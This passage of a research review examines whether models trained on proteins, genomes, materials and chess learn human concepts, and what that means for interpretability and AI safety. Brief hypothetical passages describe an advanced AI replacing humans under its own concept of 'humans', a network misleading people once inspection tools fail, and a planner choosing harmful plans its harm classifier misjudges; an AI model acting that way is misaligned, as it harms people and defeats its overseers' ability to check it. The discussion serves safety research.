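Simon and Zou also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, to describe 1,200 of the features. They then tested how well the descriptions predicted each feature's activity in new proteins. The median correlation was 0.72, and features that matched Swiss-Prot were only slightly more likely to have a good description. Many of the unlabelled features can therefore be put into words, although Claude had the proteins' database entries when it wrote the descriptions.

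*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces a genome model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from many kinds of organism. One of its features seemed to mark prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. In some it was active almost only at prophages, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. A feature can roughly match a human category without having the same boundaries in every genome.

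### Do scientific models converge?

If nature determines how a good learner should represent matter, different scientific models should represent it in similar ways. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues tested this with 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). Some models took molecules as input in the form of text strings, others took the positions of atoms in space, and others worked with proteins.

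On a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, models that read molecules as strings agreed with models that received atomic positions more strongly than any language model had previously been found to agree with an image model. The test molecules were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the string implied most of the shape, which makes the agreement less surprising. Protein models that read sequences agreed with those that received structures almost twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and position models did for small molecules.

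Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were also more similar to the most accurate one, as Huh and colleagues' Platonic hypothesis predicts. But all these models had learned to predict energy, and that shared target might explain the convergence, just as training on the same category names might explain the similar word directions that Murphy and Brostow found in image networks. The energy labels, however, depend mostly on physics rather than on human decisions such as what counts as a terrier.

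Training data still mattered, and seemed to matter more than architecture. A version of the model MACE trained on small molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including another version of MACE with a very similar design.

Convergence also broke down on unfamiliar inputs. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave molecules to models that had mostly learned from materials, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information. By measures of overall structure, the models agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials, because they had all lost much the same information.

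In an extreme case, two models might record only how many atoms an unfamiliar molecule has. They would agree perfectly about which molecules are alike, giving an RSA correlation of 1, but neither could tell ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, from dimethyl ether, a gas made of exactly the same atoms. High agreement is therefore evidence of a shared picture of the world only if the models also keep the distinctions that matter. The satellite and cell networks in Raugel and colleagues' experiment may have similarly lost distinctions when given everyday photographs, which would have lowered their encoding scores.

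Nobody compared these 59 models with people. The study supports the claim in Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis that different learners converge, at least on familiar inputs. It doesn't test the hypothesis's separate claim that human concepts are among the things they converge on.

### The bias of starting from a human list

The chess, protein and genome studies compare models with human concepts, but they mostly start from a list of those concepts and can find only what is on it. This can make a network look more human than it is. Suppose a network has 1,000 features, and researchers test it for 120 human concepts. If 100 of the features each match a different concept on the list, the researchers will find 83% of the concepts, even though 90% of the features match nothing on the list. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study.

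How researchers present results can add to the bias. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, an online tool for exploring Evo's features, shows those that match known genomic concepts, ranked by how closely they match. This helps biologists, but visitors learn little about how much of the model has no human counterpart.

Catalogues are also incomplete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns in proteins held only about 350 in 2025, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work. A feature that matches nothing in such a database might be alien to human thinking, or it might be one that biologists would recognise at once but haven't catalogued.

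A different problem is that scientists fitted their categories to the world. Biologists identify a motif by lining up stretches of protein that do the same job and seeing which amino acids recur. ESM-2 also learns which amino acids recur together, so we should expect them to agree sometimes. Stockfish's concepts likewise survived because they help to win games. Scientific lists also leave out categories that failed, such as phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

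Agreement with such a list is evidence for the world account of scientific categories, since people and machines found the same regularities separately. But it can't show that a learner would also learn categories that depend on human needs and customs, such as cups, sports equipment or royal objects.

### Controls that would correct for it

The most direct control is to probe for made-up concepts that are as common and as hard to compute as the human ones. In chess, mobility depends on how many squares a player's pieces can reach. A made-up counterpart could be the number of squares that exactly two of the player's pieces can reach, which takes about as much work to compute but isn't a standard chess concept. If probes predict mobility much more accurately than the counterpart, the network would seem to represent the human concept better. If they predict both equally well, the network may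 just contain enough information about moves to support any concept of this kind.

Existing controls don't test this. Random numbers have no connection to the position, so any real concept should outperform them. The comparison with shuffled weights shows that ESM-2 learned its features through training, but not that human concepts stand out among the things it learned.

Researchers could also start from the model by drawing a random sample of its features, asking experts who don't know where the features came from to identify them, and reporting the share that nobody recognises. McGrath and colleagues took a step in this direction by breaking AlphaZero's layers into 720 patterns without using a list of human concepts. Some were easy to understand, such as a count of the opposing pieces that could move to each square, but most of those in later layers remain unexplained. *Bridging the Human-AI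 Knowledge Gap* (2023) also extracted concepts from AlphaZero without a list, and went further by comparing its games with human ones to check that the concepts were new.

A few features may account for most of a model's performance, so counting features isn't enough. *PLM-eXplain* offers a way to measure this by splitting a protein model's embedding into a part that represents known, hand-designed properties and a part that holds the rest. Researchers could test how well each part predicts something useful on its own. If the remainder predicted nearly as well as the whole embedding, much of what the model had learned would lie outside those known properties.

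Models can also be compared with physical measurements, such as distances within a folded protein, that don't depend on human labels. The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes work on attention weights, which control how much a network draws on one part of a sequence when processing another. In protein language models, up to 63% of the strongest weights connected amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. According to the review, this is a correlation, so the models may not rely on the folded structure to make their predictions.

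## What follows for understanding and directing systems trained on non-human data

AlphaZero developed human chess concepts without seeing human games, so McGrath and colleagues expect researchers to find concepts that people can understand, familiar or new, in a wider range of systems. The range depends on which account of human-likeness is right.

The world, word and selection accounts lead to different predictions about a network that learns from a thermal camera on a tree in a forest, without captions and with nobody choosing the shots. On the world account, people should be able to understand most of its categories, because warm, moving things differ from trees and rocks in many correlated ways. The network should form something like "animal", and probably "bird" and "deer" too. On the word account, the broad groups might still match ours, but the finer distinctions should differ. For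 example, the network might sort animals by how well their coats hold heat, and group huskies with wolves but not with greyhounds. On the selection account, the difference from our categories should depend on how far the data are from human life. A thermal camera in a kitchen should produce more familiar categories than one in a forest, and one beside a volcanic vent on the sea floor should produce stranger ones.

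Simulations and games are harder to classify because people build them. A driving simulator contains cars and pedestrians as separate objects because programmers made them separately, so a network's learning to tell them apart there is poor evidence for the world account. In self-play, people fix the rules, but the program's own play determines which positions it sees. The selection account therefore predicts the most drift from human categories in positions that human games seldom reach.

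A system can also lack a concept because of its sensor, as when satellite images are too coarse to show a dog. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first develops a concept of blue, that probably isn't evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the second never received the information. This is reasonable, but it lets a defender of the hypothesis attribute any missing concept to the sensor. One way to check is to train a classifier with labels on the same recordings. If it can separate dogs from wolves and the network trained without labels can't, the sensor did capture enough information to tell them apart.

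### Finding a human concept inside a machine

The safety argument for natural abstractions starts from the fact that people want to direct machines in terms of things people care about. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth points out that people care about things like trees and windows, and hardly ever about fluctuations in quantum fields. If a machine already represents the things people care about, developers can look for those representations and use them to monitor the machine or set its goals.

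Wentworth uses the way babies learn words to illustrate how much a shared stock of concepts would help. A rule for recognising apples has to give a yes or no for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images. A labelled example at best halves the number of remaining rules, so a learner that considered every possible rule would need about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies often need only one or two, so they must favour a small set of likely categories before they hear the word. Natural abstractions could explain where that set comes from.

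The same reasoning applies to searching a network for a human concept. Suppose the network has 10,240 features, as in Simon and Zou's protein study, and one of them matches the concept. If each of the others agrees with the concept on half of all examples, by chance, about ten wrong features will still fit after ten examples, and the expected number after 20 is 0.01. Finding the concept would then take few examples, provided the network has a feature that matches it.

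Wentworth describes the alternative in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. As he reads him, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his pessimism about controlling advanced systems, expects machines to think in concepts fundamentally alien to ours. In the extreme case, those concepts can't be faithfully translated into human ones. A machine couldn't follow instructions as people mean them, because it couldn't represent what the words refer to. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would apply its own category of "humans" and might replace us with something that also fits but takes fewer resources. Inspecting its internals would reveal only weak correlations with our concepts, and these would fail in new situations. In a milder case, a translation exists but is so long that developers would have to specify it with great precision.

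Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable if natural abstraction basically failed, but he gives only about 10–20% to Yudkowsky being right that it does. Much of his optimism therefore rests on the empirical claim that natural abstraction holds, and most of the evidence for that claim comes from systems trained on human data.

Good performance wouldn't guarantee readable concepts either. Wentworth acknowledges in the AXRP interview that a system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally even though everything in between looked like noise. But he expects training to favour solutions that keep working when the data change slightly, and he expects those solutions to use natural abstractions.

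### Harm and consent

The concepts that matter most for safety may be more like "justice" than "dog", in that they depend on facts that images don't show. Two films of the same operation could match in every pixel even though only one patient had agreed to it. The difference lies in an earlier conversation, a signed form and customs about what counts as agreement, so a network trained only on films of operations would have no way to learn it.

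A reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* predicts that how much a machine's concepts differ from ours will depend on the kind of concept. Purely predictive concepts, such as "electron", could well be similar. Concepts about what one can do with things should differ more, and concepts whose boundaries depend on how the thinker works should differ most. "Easy to understand" is one of these, since a machine that has nothing like effort might have no use for it. The reply puts human values in the same group, along with corrigibility, which roughly means a machine's willingness to let people correct it.

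Other participants in the discussion questioned which concepts belong in this class. One listed "marriage" as a concept that doesn't depend on the thinker. Another objected that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that a couple had never been married, while other people would say that they had. Human institutions decide what counts as a marriage, and they disagree, so even a perfect translation of "marriage" would have to specify which institution's definition it used.

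The best answer to the objection is that human values are facts about humans, and anything that predicts human behaviour well will need to represent them. For example, a patient who never agreed to an operation may complain or sue, so consent affects events well beyond the operating theatre. For this reason, one participant expects machines that model people to represent human values fairly explicitly, but sees no reason why the machines' own goals should match those values.

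This answer works for a system trained on human text or on records of what people do. It is much weaker for one trained on proteins, radar or self-play, because those data include little or no human behaviour to predict. The defence of natural abstraction is therefore weakest on harm and consent for the systems whose concepts most need checking. A developer could add human data later, but the system would learn about people only after it had formed its other concepts without them.

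### Agreement that fails at the edges

The calculation with 10,240 features assumed that the wrong ones were easy to rule out. If a wrong feature instead agreed with the human concept of harm in 99% of ordinary cases, twenty random examples would include a disagreement only 18% of the time, and a developer would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing one. A few examples are enough to confirm rough agreement, but a developer who relied on them could easily settle on the wrong feature.

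A disagreement in 1% of cases may not matter if the system only labels pictures, but it matters much more if the system searches for plans. Suppose a program compares 1,000 ways to run a factory and picks the cheapest one that it classes as harmless. It classifies 990 of them correctly, but the other ten pass its test even though they injure people. If those ten are the cheapest because they cut corners on safety, the program will pick one of them every time, even though it misclassifies only 1% of the plans.

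Developers can reduce this risk by choosing their examples instead of drawing them at random. If two features fit the examples so far, one case where they lead to different answers is enough to decide between them, as long as somebody knows the right answer. Somebody usually does for thermal images of animals, but when a system that models protein folding or radar echoes proposes an unfamiliar plan, even experts may not know whether the result would be harmful.

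### Concepts that people don't have yet

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that as a machine becomes more capable than people, its concepts of ordinary perceptible things, such as dogs and tables, will stay much as they are. This claim is narrower than the world account because it concerns a system that can already recognise dogs reliably. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use, so the system may keep using those features as it improves.

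Theoretical concepts change more than everyday ones. People have kept the concept "dog" since ancient Greece but have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics. According to the essay, a machine that passed human ability would very likely go on to invent new physics and mathematics. The essay also predicts that machines will invent special-purpose concepts, as people did with "pawn" when they invented chess. New concepts take computation to develop and can take a lot of computation to use, which is why people don't use quantum mechanics to aim cannons, but this limits a machine less as its computing power grows.

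If the essay is right, tools for reading a network's internals could work well for a while and then fail as the network passes human ability. The essay compares this to a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. The network could mislead people more easily, since they would have trouble checking its explanations. According to the essay, alien concepts would probably make direct inspection fail but might cause fewer problems for automated methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. That seems optimistic, because the judge still has to follow the arguments.

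### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to world champions

An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily beyond human understanding. After extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. (This is the published version of the preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.)

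They represented a concept as a direction v in one layer of AlphaZero's network. If a concept motivates the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers, the network's state should lie further along v in that line than in a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore solved

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

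Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's numbers after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. The researchers minimised the sum of the absolute values in v, which keeps most of them at zero, as in the probes for human chess concepts. The inequality also needs some margin, because a v of all zeros would otherwise satisfy it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

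The researchers looked for candidate concepts mainly in positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

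Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved a new set, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
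| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since eight gains, three ties and two losses imply at least 0.3 if the concepts are independent. The gain would still be more than twice a standard error of 0.3.

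No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the second set. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players could predict AlphaZero. Being able to predict its moves is useful for anyone supervising such a system, but a person can predict a move without understanding the reason for it.

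One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White then gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better, but White would be lost if Black's pawn had not advanced. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

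Strong players know each part of the plan, but the combination is new. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle shares with others for the same concept. People can apparently learn a machine's category from examples before anyone has named it, which is encouraging for systems trained on non-human data.

But these were the easiest cases to teach. The filters had discarded nearly all the candidates, and the students were among the best in the world at a game that people have studied for centuries. Nobody has comparable experience reading raw radar signals or amino acid sequences.

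### Captions, judgements and searches

Developers who want to understand a system's concepts can try to make those concepts more like human ones, or try to learn the concepts it already has.

| Response | Main cost | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Adding captions | People who can describe the data, often experts | Distinctions that nobody writes down |
| Training on human judgements | Large numbers of comparisons that people can make reliably | Distinctions too faint to affect the comparisons |
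| Searching for unnamed concepts | Access to the network's internals and time from skilled people | Concepts that the search misses or its filters discard |

People have already written hundreds of millions of captions for photographs, but somebody would have to produce them for cell images or radar. These captions would probably help most with distinctions that experts mention, as captions did with car models in Liu and colleagues' matched networks. A system trained on them could describe its inputs in ordinary language while basing its decisions on something that no caption had covered. Its descriptions would be accurate but incomplete, and their accuracy would make the omission harder to notice.

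Training a network on human judgements requires people who can make them. Almost anyone can pick the odd one out of a lizard, a dog and a fern, but few people could do so for three protein sequences. Such training can also leave in place distinctions that the network makes and people don't. Suppose a network's embedding is (3a, 0.3c), where a is a distinction people make and c is one they don't, each +1 or −1. Two inputs that share a but differ in c have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so c almost never changes which item is the odd one out, and the network appears to group things as people do. But a later layer can multiply the second number by ten and give both distinctions equal weight in a decision.

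A search for unnamed concepts can find c because it starts from the network rather than from human similarity judgements. But it takes more work per concept. Schut and colleagues needed several world champions to test 13 concepts. Their method also relied on AlphaZero's search to supply preferred and rejected lines, and a network that only classifies sensor readings has no such search. The method assumed that concepts are directions in a layer, so it would miss any that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

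Training on captions or judgements first could make unfamiliar concepts fainter without removing them, so a later search would be more likely to miss them. It would be safer to search an untouched copy of the network first, record the directions found, and look for them again after the training. If a direction had become faint but altering it still changed the system's decisions, the training would have made the concept harder to detect while the system continued to use it.
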